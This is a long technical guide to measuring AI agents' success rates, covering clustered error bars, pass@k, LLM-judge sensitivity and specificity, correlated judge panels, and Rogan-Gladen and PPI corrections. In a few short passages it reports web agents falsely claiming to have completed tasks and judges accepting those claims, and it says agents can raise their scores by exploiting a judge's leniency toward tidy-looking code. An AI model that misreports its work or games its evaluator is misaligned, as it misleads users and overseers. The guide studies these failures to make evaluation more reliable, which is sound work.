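Published estimates of how much raters differ in leniency vary widely. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, these differences accounted for 27% to 33% of the variation in education practitioners' ratings of the test items. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), they accounted for only about 0.05% of the variation left after allowing for the model and the criterion, but that study had only three raters per attribute, too few to measure such differences well. The shop's assumed 5 points would be about 1% of the variation in its labels. Even that small share produces a design effect of about 3 when each rater labels 200 episodes.

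In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when evaluators ignore who gave which label. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, and simulated two models, one of which had 30% of its responses randomly altered. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when they kept track of them. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good. In a second data set, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, keeping track of the batches raised the number of labels needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

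Results from other studies seem to differ on whether it is better to collect more ratings per item or more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the answer depended on the metric, with some benefiting more from extra ratings per item. A served rate is a simple average, so it is usually best to spread a fixed number of labels over many episodes and many people. The shop still needs two labels on some episodes to measure agreement.

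### Handling tasks and raters together

*Two-way clustering* accounts for both sources of dependence in one standard error. The evaluator calculates the variance three times, clustering by task, by rater, and by each combination of task and rater, and then combines the results:

V = V(task) + V(rater) − V(task and rater)

The subtraction avoids counting the overlap twice. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used this approach in a study of political bias, where a language model answered up to 116 survey questions for each of 2,700 invented biographies. The large effect of a biography's ideology remained after two-way clustering, but several small effects of race and age did not.

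Two-way clustering needs many clusters of both kinds, so it would not work with raters A and B alone. A *mixed model* directly estimates how much task difficulty and rater leniency vary. For pass-or-fail labels, it usually adds the effects on a log-odds scale, which keeps predicted rates between 0% and 100%. NIST fitted such models, with effects for questions rather than raters, to results from 22 language models. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions about the data. With only two raters, a mixed model can't estimate the spread of leniency well either. The shop would have to recruit more raters or take a plausible spread from earlier work, as Qiu did with ρ.

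### Intervals for small samples

Even when episodes are independent, the simple formula can fail if there are few of them. For 20 passes out of 20, it gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap does too, because resampling 20 passes always produces 20 passes.

The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. Its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

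where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If every episode passes, the lower end simplifies to n / (n + z²). With 20 passes this is 20 / 23.84, the 84% given earlier.

The simple formula's bell curve comes from the central limit theorem, the "CLT" in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. For that paper, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using 100 true success rates and 200 data sets for each rate and size. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely. For 20 passes out of 20, the Bayesian interval runs from 84% to 99.9%. The older Clopper-Pearson method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

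Error bars for a small sample are harder to get right when the episodes are related. In simulations of clustered questions, both the simple and the clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. It assumes that each task has its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, and estimates the overall rate and the scatter. The comparison favoured this model somewhat, because the simulated data followed its assumptions exactly.

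Suppose the 20 passes were four attempts at each of five tasks. Miller's formula would still give an error of zero, and because no attempt failed, the shop couldn't estimate from these results how strongly attempts at the same task are related. If it used the ρ = 0.6 from its main test, the 20 episodes would carry about as much information as seven independent ones. Putting seven passes out of seven into the Wilson formula lowers the bottom of the interval from 84% to about 65%.

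### One attempt, any attempt or every attempt

Repeated attempts also let the shop calculate the lenient and strict alternatives to the served rate, success in at least one attempt and success in all of them. Papers often call these *pass@k* and *pass^k*, where k is the number of attempts. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and succeeded in c of them, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

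pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator then averages over tasks. With four attempts and k = 4, this simply means counting the tasks with at least one pass and the tasks with four. By the judge's labels, the shop gets these results:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | What it could promise a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over attempts | 75% | 70% to 80% | The chance that a request works the first time |
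| At least one success in four | 86% | 81% to 91% | The chance that a request works within four tries |
| Success in all four | 59% | 52% to 66% | The chance that the same request works four times in a row |

Success in at least one of several attempts is useful only if someone can recognise the good attempt and the failed ones do no harm. A programmer can test four versions of the code and keep one that works, but a customer who asks for a refund four times might get two refunds, or might believe a false report after the first attempt and never try again.

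Success in every attempt matters for a job the agent repeats, such as placing the same order each week, but it doesn't describe a customer with four different requests. If those requests are unrelated, her chance of success with all four is 0.75⁴, or 32%. The figure for repeating one request is higher, at 59%, because an agent that succeeds at a task once will probably succeed at it again.

The gaps between these measures can be large. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, with its training scaffold, solved 34.4% of coding tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times. A developer could truthfully advertise any of these numbers, so anyone publishing a rate should state how many attempts the agent had and how many had to succeed.

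## How LLM judges err

The shop's error bars don't account for the judge's mistakes. In the audit set, the judge gave the wrong verdict in 38 of 200 episodes.

### What the judge sees and returns

An evaluator setting up a judge decides how much of the record the judge reads, what rules it applies and how its answer becomes a label. *iOSWorld*, the test of phone agents, uses GPT-5.4 Mini as its judge. The judge receives the user's request, a screenshot from before each step, the agent's actions, the final screen, the agent's final answer and a rubric of about eight criteria for the task. It is told to pass an episode only if the agent fully achieved the goal. It returns a pass or fail for the whole task and for each criterion, with reasons.

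A judge's labels can depend on how much of the agent's record it sees at once. *iOSWorld* also tested a judge that saw one screenshot at a time and counted a criterion as met if any single screen seemed to satisfy it. This judge was too lenient, marking an average of 83% of a task's criteria as met, while human annotators marked 70%. Its kappa with the annotators on whole tasks was 0.61, compared with 0.77 for the judge that saw the full record. A judge that sees only a correctly completed booking form can't tell that the agent later closed the form without submitting it.

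Long episodes may not fit into the judge's input. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested judges on computer-use episodes, which can run to hundreds of steps, and several models returned errors because the record was too large or had too many images. An evaluator who shortens the record to make it fit may cut the step where the agent went wrong.

The format of the judge's answer also matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns against asking for a score before the reasons, because the judge may then make up reasons to fit the score. If the judge can also answer "partial", the evaluator has to decide whether that counts as a pass. *ParaAgent* (2026), which uses a judge's verdicts to train agents, counts "partial" as a failure.

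### Two error rates

These are the judge's verdicts in the audit set, compared with the final labels:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Not served | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly served episodes that the judge passes, here 114 / 120, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of truly unserved episodes that it fails, here 48 / 80, or 60%. Both are estimates from small samples, with Wilson intervals of 90% to 98% for sensitivity and 49% to 70% for specificity.

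With 32 false passes and only 6 false fails, the judge passes 26 more episodes than it should and puts the served rate at 73% instead of 60%. You can't tell this from its 81% accuracy, because a judge that made 19 mistakes in each direction would be equally accurate and still get the served rate exactly right.

*Precision* is the share of the judge's passes that are correct, here 114 / 146, or 78%. It depends on the agent as well as the judge. At the same judge sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 96% for an agent that served 90% of its users and 50% for one that served 30%, because a worse agent produces more failures that the judge can pass by mistake.

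Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict. Such a judge has good *calibration* if, for example, the agent served the user in 80% of the episodes that the judge rated at 80%. The shop's judge gives only verdicts, but the audit set can be used to estimate the probability that goes with each one. A pass means a 78% chance that the agent served the user, and a fail means an 11% chance.

The judge does worse where human raters disagree. It correctly fails 42 of the 60 episodes that both raters called not served (70%), but only 6 of the 20 contested episodes that were adjudicated as not served (30%). If the shop had left contested episodes out of the audit, it would have overestimated the judge's specificity by 10 points.

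### Twelve judges of web agents

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first benchmark for LLM judges of web agents. It contains 1,302 episodes from agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks came from five existing tests and ranged from online shopping to work in office software. Six experts labelled whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had repeated itself without making progress. A second expert relabelled the GPT-4o agent's episodes from one of the tests and agreed with the first on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of them.

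Lù and colleagues then compared 12 judges with the experts on the 1,106 episodes reserved for testing. The judges used different language models and saw the web pages in different forms, such as a screenshot of the last page or a text outline of it. No judge was best on all five tests. The table shows the tests' own scripted graders and two of the judges, both of which used the text outline. The paper doesn't report specificity, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

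| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 83% | 87% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 86% | 80% | 62% |
| Scripted graders | 56% | 96% | 84% |

The GPT-4o judge had the highest precision of the 12, but 30% of the episodes it passed were failures. Lù and colleagues leave out the restriction to passed episodes when they conclude that judges wrongly mark 30% of episodes as successful. The judge passed about 13% of all failures. Its precision was much lower than its specificity because failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one.

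The scripted graders made the opposite mistake. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed, because the script accepted only the name by itself.

In September 2026, Huang reanalysed all 1,302 episodes. The scripted graders missed 42.3% of the successes and understated the overall success rate by 8.6 percentage points. The GPT-4o-mini judge passed 18.0% of the failures and overstated the rate by 7.9 points. It ranked GPT-4o first, whereas the experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first. By the experts' labels, GPT-4o succeeded 32.8% of the time and Claude 33.9%, so the judge only had to overstate GPT-4o's rate by slightly more than Claude's to reverse their order.

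An error of the same size for every agent would leave the ranking intact. The GPT-4o judge's error varied a great deal, as these success rates from the test episodes show:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Scripted graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

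The judge added 9.4 points to Qwen's rate but only half a point to Llama's. If its overall error rates had applied to every agent, it would have passed about 25% of Llama's episodes instead of 17.5%. One reason for the gap is that Llama can't read images and skipped a visual test on which the judge was especially lenient. Leaving out that test lowers the expected figure only to about 23%, although some of the remaining difference could be random error. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the episodes it reads, so evaluators can't safely apply rates measured on one agent to another.

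A judge's reliability also depends on the question it is asked. Experts found side effects in about 7% of the test episodes, but the GPT-4o judge reported them in more than three-quarters, so over 90% of its warnings were false. It was much better at detecting repetition, catching 97% of cases, and 80% of its warnings were correct. Repeated actions are easy to see in a list of steps, whereas recognising an unnecessary action requires knowing what the task needed.

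Lù and colleagues also read episodes that a GPT-4o judge had got wrong. In several, the judge had accepted the agent's account of what it did. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page, and the agent opened one from the first row but described it as the right one. The judge, which had no screenshot, accepted that description. In another episode, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Sometimes the judge missed part of the request. When one user asked for a box of cereal to be bought, the agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

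### Newer judges

The models in AgentRewardBench are now old, and judges have probably improved since. *iOSWorld*, published in June 2026, compared its GPT-5.4 Mini judge with human annotators on 128 episodes by Claude Opus 4.6. The judge matched the annotators in 89% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.77. It made 6 false passes and 8 false fails, which implies a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 92%. These two percentages are approximate because the paper elsewhere gives a human pass rate that doesn't fit the counts. The tasks and agents also differ from those in AgentRewardBench, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't directly measure progress.

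A newer or larger model is not always a better judge. The developers of *iOSWorld* had five other models judge the same 128 episodes, of which the annotators had passed about 41%:

| Judge | Kappa with people | Episodes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
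| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

The full-size GPT-5.4 was far too strict. It failed 27 episodes that the annotators had passed and passed only one that they had failed. Switching from GPT-5.4 Mini to GPT-5.4 in the hope of better labels would have cut the agent's reported success rate almost in half.

Agreement may also be lower for other agents. The GPT-5.4 Mini judge agreed with people on 75% of 32 episodes by Gemini 3 Flash and 81% of 32 episodes by an agent based on GPT-5.4 Mini. With so few episodes, the drop from 89% could be due to chance, but an evaluator can't assume 89% agreement for every agent. In another test of phone agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, judges mislabelled between 9% and 24% of episodes.

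Newer judges still make more mistakes on some questions than on others. The GPT-5.4 Mini judge made no mistakes on the 27 criteria about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but it was wrong on 15% of those about whether the agent had reported an answer correctly. In *ParaAgent*, the main judge agreed with human labels on quality in 89% of 100 episodes, on faithfulness in 83%, and on usefulness in 81%. Do and colleagues suggest that judges of coding agents do poorly at assessing instruction-following because they have to track everything the agent did across long logs and decide whether, taken together, it fulfilled the user's request.

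### The tendency to pass bad work

The shop's judge rarely rejects good work but often accepts bad work. Researchers at the National University of Singapore found a more extreme version of this pattern in *Beyond Consensus* (2025). They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. According to their summary, AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

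A judge that misses most invalid feedback can still look accurate if most of the feedback it sees is valid. With a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 25% and 90% valid feedback, it would be right 89% of the time, while a judge that passed everything would be right 90% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions for real customers, argues that research on judges usually tests whether they rank answers as people do and seldom tests which defects they miss.

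A lenient judge can overstate or understate the served rate, depending on how many users the agent truly serves. The shop's judge passes 40% of failures and fails 5% of successes. If the agent serves fewer than 89% of users, false passes outnumber false fails and the judge overstates the rate. Above 89%, there are so few failures that false fails outnumber false passes, and the judge understates the rate.

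According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, LLM judges are lenient toward code that looks good on the surface. Tidy structure and descriptive comments can hide a defect that appears only when the program runs. This bias is especially harmful when developers use the judge's scores to improve an agent. Random mistakes give the agent little to exploit, but if the judge consistently rewards tidy-looking work, the agent can raise its score by producing more of it.

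Judges can also be too strict, as GPT-5.4 was in *iOSWorld*. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that failed an agent because the agent's explanation lacked a particular phrase from the reference answer. The shop therefore has to measure both how often its own judge passes agents that should fail and how often it fails agents that should pass.

*BabelJudge* (2026) describes two biases specific to judging agent episodes: a preference for longer episodes, even if the extra steps achieve nothing, and a failure to notice that an agent called a tool that doesn't exist. To test for these biases, its developers damage a good episode, for example by adding useless steps or an invented tool call, and check whether the judge still prefers the original. This requires no human labels, because the original is better by design.

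A judge that can investigate for itself can still be misled by a false warning. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to a database checked whether an agent had transferred its contents correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false warning, supposedly from an expert, that something was wrong. That judge scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

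Judges may also favour answers written by their own model. *iOSWorld* checked for this by having an OpenAI judge and then a Gemini judge mark the same episodes by two OpenAI agents. The Gemini judge's pass rate was 3 percentage points higher on average. That is some evidence against favouritism, though the Gemini judge might be more lenient with all agents.

*Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a more general way to look for biases in judges. Its statistical model estimates how scores depend on who graded the answer, which model wrote it and properties such as its length. An evaluator who has labels from both people and a judge can use it to compare the agents and estimate the judge's biases at the same time, with a margin of error for each bias.

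### Repeating the same mistakes

Evaluators sometimes check a judge by running it twice on the same material. This measures whether its verdicts are stable, not whether they are correct. If the shop's judge passed the same 146 audit episodes every time, it would be perfectly consistent, but 32 of those passes would still be wrong. A majority vote over repeated runs would not correct any of them.

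In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges that compared pairs of chatbot answers. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would choose the first answer half the time. They measured *position bias* as how far the share of first answers chosen was from one half. They also ran 16 of the judges three to five times on the same pairs to see whether the verdicts changed.

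| Judge | Consistency across runs | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study and also the most biased, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time. A fixed preference like this raises consistency because it produces the same choice on every run. On JudgeBench, a set of harder comparisons with objectively correct answers, its kappa with the reference labels was only 0.29.

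Position bias could arise if the shop asked a judge to compare episodes by two agents, but not if the judge labels one episode at a time. The shop could show the judge each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the judge's choice changes. Norman and colleagues found much smaller biases in some judges, including 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also found almost no preference for longer answers in any of the 21 judges, though they used only one set of instructions.

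A judge that does well on one kind of material may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, but the second-lowest on JudgeBench. The shop would learn more from testing a judge on its own customer-service episodes than from a public ranking of judges.

### Why nine judges can count as two

Another common remedy is to have several judges vote. As with human raters, this works well only if the judges' mistakes are largely independent. But language models learn from similar data and often fail on the same items, so nine votes contain much less information than nine independent votes would.

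The design effect for repeated attempts at one task applies here too, with ρ now the average correlation between two judges' errors. A panel of n judges is therefore worth

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number was

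9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6, where ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

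Many of these errors may be reasonable opinions, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree. If the annotators split 55 to 45 and all nine models side with the minority, their answers count as nine shared mistakes. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Nobody has shown that the same figures apply to agent episodes.

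Using models from different companies doesn't eliminate correlation between the judges. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar results when judges chose between chatbot answers. Their main panel had ten judges: five open-weight models, each run with two prompts. The judges had an average correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges. More accurate judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

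Treating every vote as a separate observation can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 pairs of answers. In each pair, the reference labels marked one answer as better. A pooled test, which treated the ten judges' votes as 1,000 independent observations, found a significant preference for the better answers in 79% of samples. A test that treated each pair as one observation found one in 52%. The preference found by the pooled test matched the reference labels, but the test overstated how strongly the votes supported it. On maths questions, the two tests almost always led to the same conclusion.

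If the shop used a panel, it should likewise combine the votes into one label or score per episode before calculating its clustered interval.

### What a panel can do

*LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a varied panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge at as little as one-seventh of the cost. Kohli points out that the study compared the panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. In Kohli's own tests, the panel roughly matched the best single judge on one set of items and was 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points less accurate on three others. But finding the best judge takes human labels, so an evaluator who has none might reasonably prefer a panel to the risk of choosing a bad judge.

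The effective number also doesn't predict a panel's accuracy, because independent errors help only if the judges are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading commercial models with five open-weight ones and got an effective number of 3.83. On one set of pairs, this panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, whose effective number was only 1.41. On another set, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

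The voting rule matters too, especially if the judges are all lenient. Suppose the shop had three judges, each with its current judge's sensitivity and specificity, and their errors were independent:

| Rule for passing an episode | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One judge passes it | 95% | 60% |
| At least two of three pass it | 99% | 65% |
| All three pass it | 86% | 94% |

A majority vote barely improves specificity, because each judge passes bad work so often. If specificity were below 50%, a majority vote would make it worse. Requiring every judge to pass the work catches far more failures but also rejects more good work. If the judges' errors were correlated, either rule would help less.

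AICET found that a veto can work well for lenient judges. A majority vote among its 14 judges reduced the largest error in estimating a model's quality only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid cut that error to 2.8%. The right number of vetoes depends on how lenient the judges are, so the shop would need labelled episodes to choose it. The same rule would reject much good work if the judges were all as strict as GPT-5.4 was in *iOSWorld*.

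Disagreement within a panel can also show where human review is most useful. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, their verdict was right 90.9% of the time, but when they disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four recent models judged 300 conversations, and any two of them disagreed on 10% to 22%, mostly ambiguous ones. The shop could first send its raters the episodes on which its judges disagree. It would also have to send them a random sample of the unanimous ones, since a false report that every judge accepts produces no disagreement.

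## Correcting the rate for a judge's errors

The shop's judge passed 75% of the 800 episodes in the main test. It passed 73% of the audit set, where the served rate was only 60% according to the final labels. The shop can use the audit set to estimate how much the judge's mistakes raised the 75%. The *Rogan-Gladen correction* estimates the served rate from the judge's pass rate, sensitivity and specificity, while *prediction-powered inference* subtracts the judge's average error from its pass rate.

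### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published their correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

A judge passes some episodes rightly, because the agent served the user, and others by mistake. If θ is the true served rate, then

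pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

With the shop's sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 60%, this comes to 0.40 + 0.55θ. An agent that served nobody would still get a pass rate of 40%, and an agent that served everybody would get 95%. Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the main test this is (0.75 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.55, or about 64%.

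The bottom of the fraction, called *Youden's index* or J, is the rate at which the judge passes served episodes minus the rate at which it passes unserved ones. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes both equally often, in which case the formula would divide by zero. Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the top of the fraction, here by a factor of 1.8. The result can fall outside the possible range. For example, a pass rate of 38% would give a served rate of −4%, so Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%.

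With a good judge, the correction can be tiny. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two peer reviewers had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Where the judge found matches in about 20% of pairs, the correction changed the figure by less than a percentage point, and none of the paper's conclusions changed. The correction matters more for rare outcomes, even with a judge this good. By the same formula, a raw rate of 5% would fall to about 2%, because most of the apparent matches would be the judge's mistakes.

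### An interval that includes the audit set

The shop knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity only from 200 episodes, so the corrected rate has more sources of random error than the pass rate does. Lee and colleagues combine them in one variance:

variance = [V + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec) / m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens) / m₁] / J²

V is the variance of the pass rate in the main test, m₀ is the number of unserved episodes in the audit set, and m₁ is the number of served ones. Lee and colleagues assume independent episodes and use p(1 − p)/n for V. The shop should instead use its clustered variance, 0.0256², or 0.00066.

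| Source of random error | Calculation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in the main test | 0.00066 | 54% |
| Specificity, from 80 episodes | 0.364² × 0.24 / 80 = 0.00040 | 33% |
| Sensitivity, from 120 episodes | 0.636² × 0.0475 / 120 = 0.00016 | 13% |

The three terms add up to 0.00121. Dividing by 0.55² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from **51% to 76%**. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples, which would move the lower end to about 50%.

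The new interval is four times as wide as the naive one, which was 72% to 78%, and reaches much lower. If the shop ignored clustering, it would get 54% to 74%. Even if it ran the judge on an unlimited number of new tasks, the margin would still be 8.4 points, because the audit set would be no larger.

Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 audited ones. The naive interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every true rate they tried.

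### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, or PPI, in 2023. It doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator takes the judge's pass rate in the main test and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's label in the audit set:

estimate = 75% + (60% − 73%) = 62%

The variance is again the sum of two parts. The main test contributes 0.00066, as before. In the audit set, the judge's label is too high in 32 episodes, too low in 6 and right in 162. The variance of these differences is 0.173, which is divided by the 200 episodes to give the audit set's contribution, 0.00087. The total gives a margin of 7.6 points.

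The 200 human labels alone give a served rate of 60%, with a smaller margin of 6.8 points. Adding 800 judge labels in this way has therefore made the estimate less precise.

The tuned version, often called PPI++, fixes this by deciding how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human rate in the audit set + λ × (judge's rate in the main test − judge's rate in the audit set)

If λ is 0, the evaluator ignores the judge, and if λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones and how precisely the evaluator knows the judge's two pass rates. For the shop, the covariance between human and judge labels is 0.132, and

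λ = (0.132 / 200) / (0.00066 + 0.00099) = 0.40

where 0.00099 is the variance of the judge's pass rate in the audit set. The estimate is 60% + 0.40 × 2 points, or about 61%, with a margin of 6.0 points.

### Why the answers differ

In this example the Rogan-Gladen correction fits the same formula, with λ equal to 1/J. All four estimates therefore start from the human rate of 60% and differ only in what they do with the 2-point gap between the judge's pass rates of 75% and 73%:

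| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.40 | 61% | ±6.0 points |
| PPI | 1 | 62% | ±7.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.82 | 64% | ±12.4 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction treats the whole gap as real. If the judge's error rates are fixed, a pass rate 2 points higher implies a served rate 3.6 points higher, because the correction multiplies the gap by 1.82. But the gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance in which tasks went into each sample, and the correction multiplies that sampling error too. Tuned PPI treats most of the gap as noise, which is sensible when both samples come from the same agent and the same population of tasks.

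PPI can be biased when the agent's served rate in the audit set differs from its current rate. Suppose the audit set came from a period when the agent served only 40% of users. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would have passed 62% of those episodes. The PPI estimate of the current served rate would then be 75% + (40% − 62%) = 53%, and the tuned PPI estimate would be about 45%, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate would still be 64%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction for this reason. In their simulations, it stayed unbiased when the audited items had a different success rate from the test items, and the other methods did not.

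PPI can't have this advantage and stay precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when an evaluator reuses one model's audit set for another model, PPI is unbiased only if λ = 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan-Gladen correction.

### Tests of the two approaches

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods when the audited items are a random sample of all items. They proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail labels, they proved that no standard method can improve on tuned PPI in large samples.

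They then simulated sets of 2,000 items with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The uncorrected judge's intervals often missed the true rate, while the corrected intervals mostly came close to the intended 90% coverage. Tuned PPI gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were only 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI.

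Chen and colleagues ran their test on real data using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged between 414 and 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models. The researchers treated a random 10% of the human votes as the audit set, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
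|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | From 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| Tuned PPI | About 90% | 27 to 30 points |

An interval 76 points wide is useless, even if it always contains the right answer. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each audit set had fewer than 50 votes. Tuned PPI did far better, but its intervals were no narrower than those from the human votes alone. The simple formula gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide for 41 to 49 votes on an evenly matched pair.

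Lee and colleagues got better results for the Rogan-Gladen correction on other Chatbot Arena data. Their 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. The correction can therefore give usable intervals, but tuned PPI is better when the audit set is a random sample from the agent under test.

### How much human labelling a judge can save

For the shop, tuned PPI cuts the margin from 6.8 points to 6.0. Reaching 6.0 with human labels alone would take about 257 episodes instead of 200, so the judge's 800 labels narrow the margin as much as about 57 more human labels would. At 20 minutes per episode, that saves about 19 hours of rating.

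More judge labels would help only up to a point. With an unlimited supply, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

human labels without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the audit set r is 0.61, so the limit is 1.58. The shop could save at most 37% of its human labels, and its margin could not fall below 5.4 points without a larger audit set.

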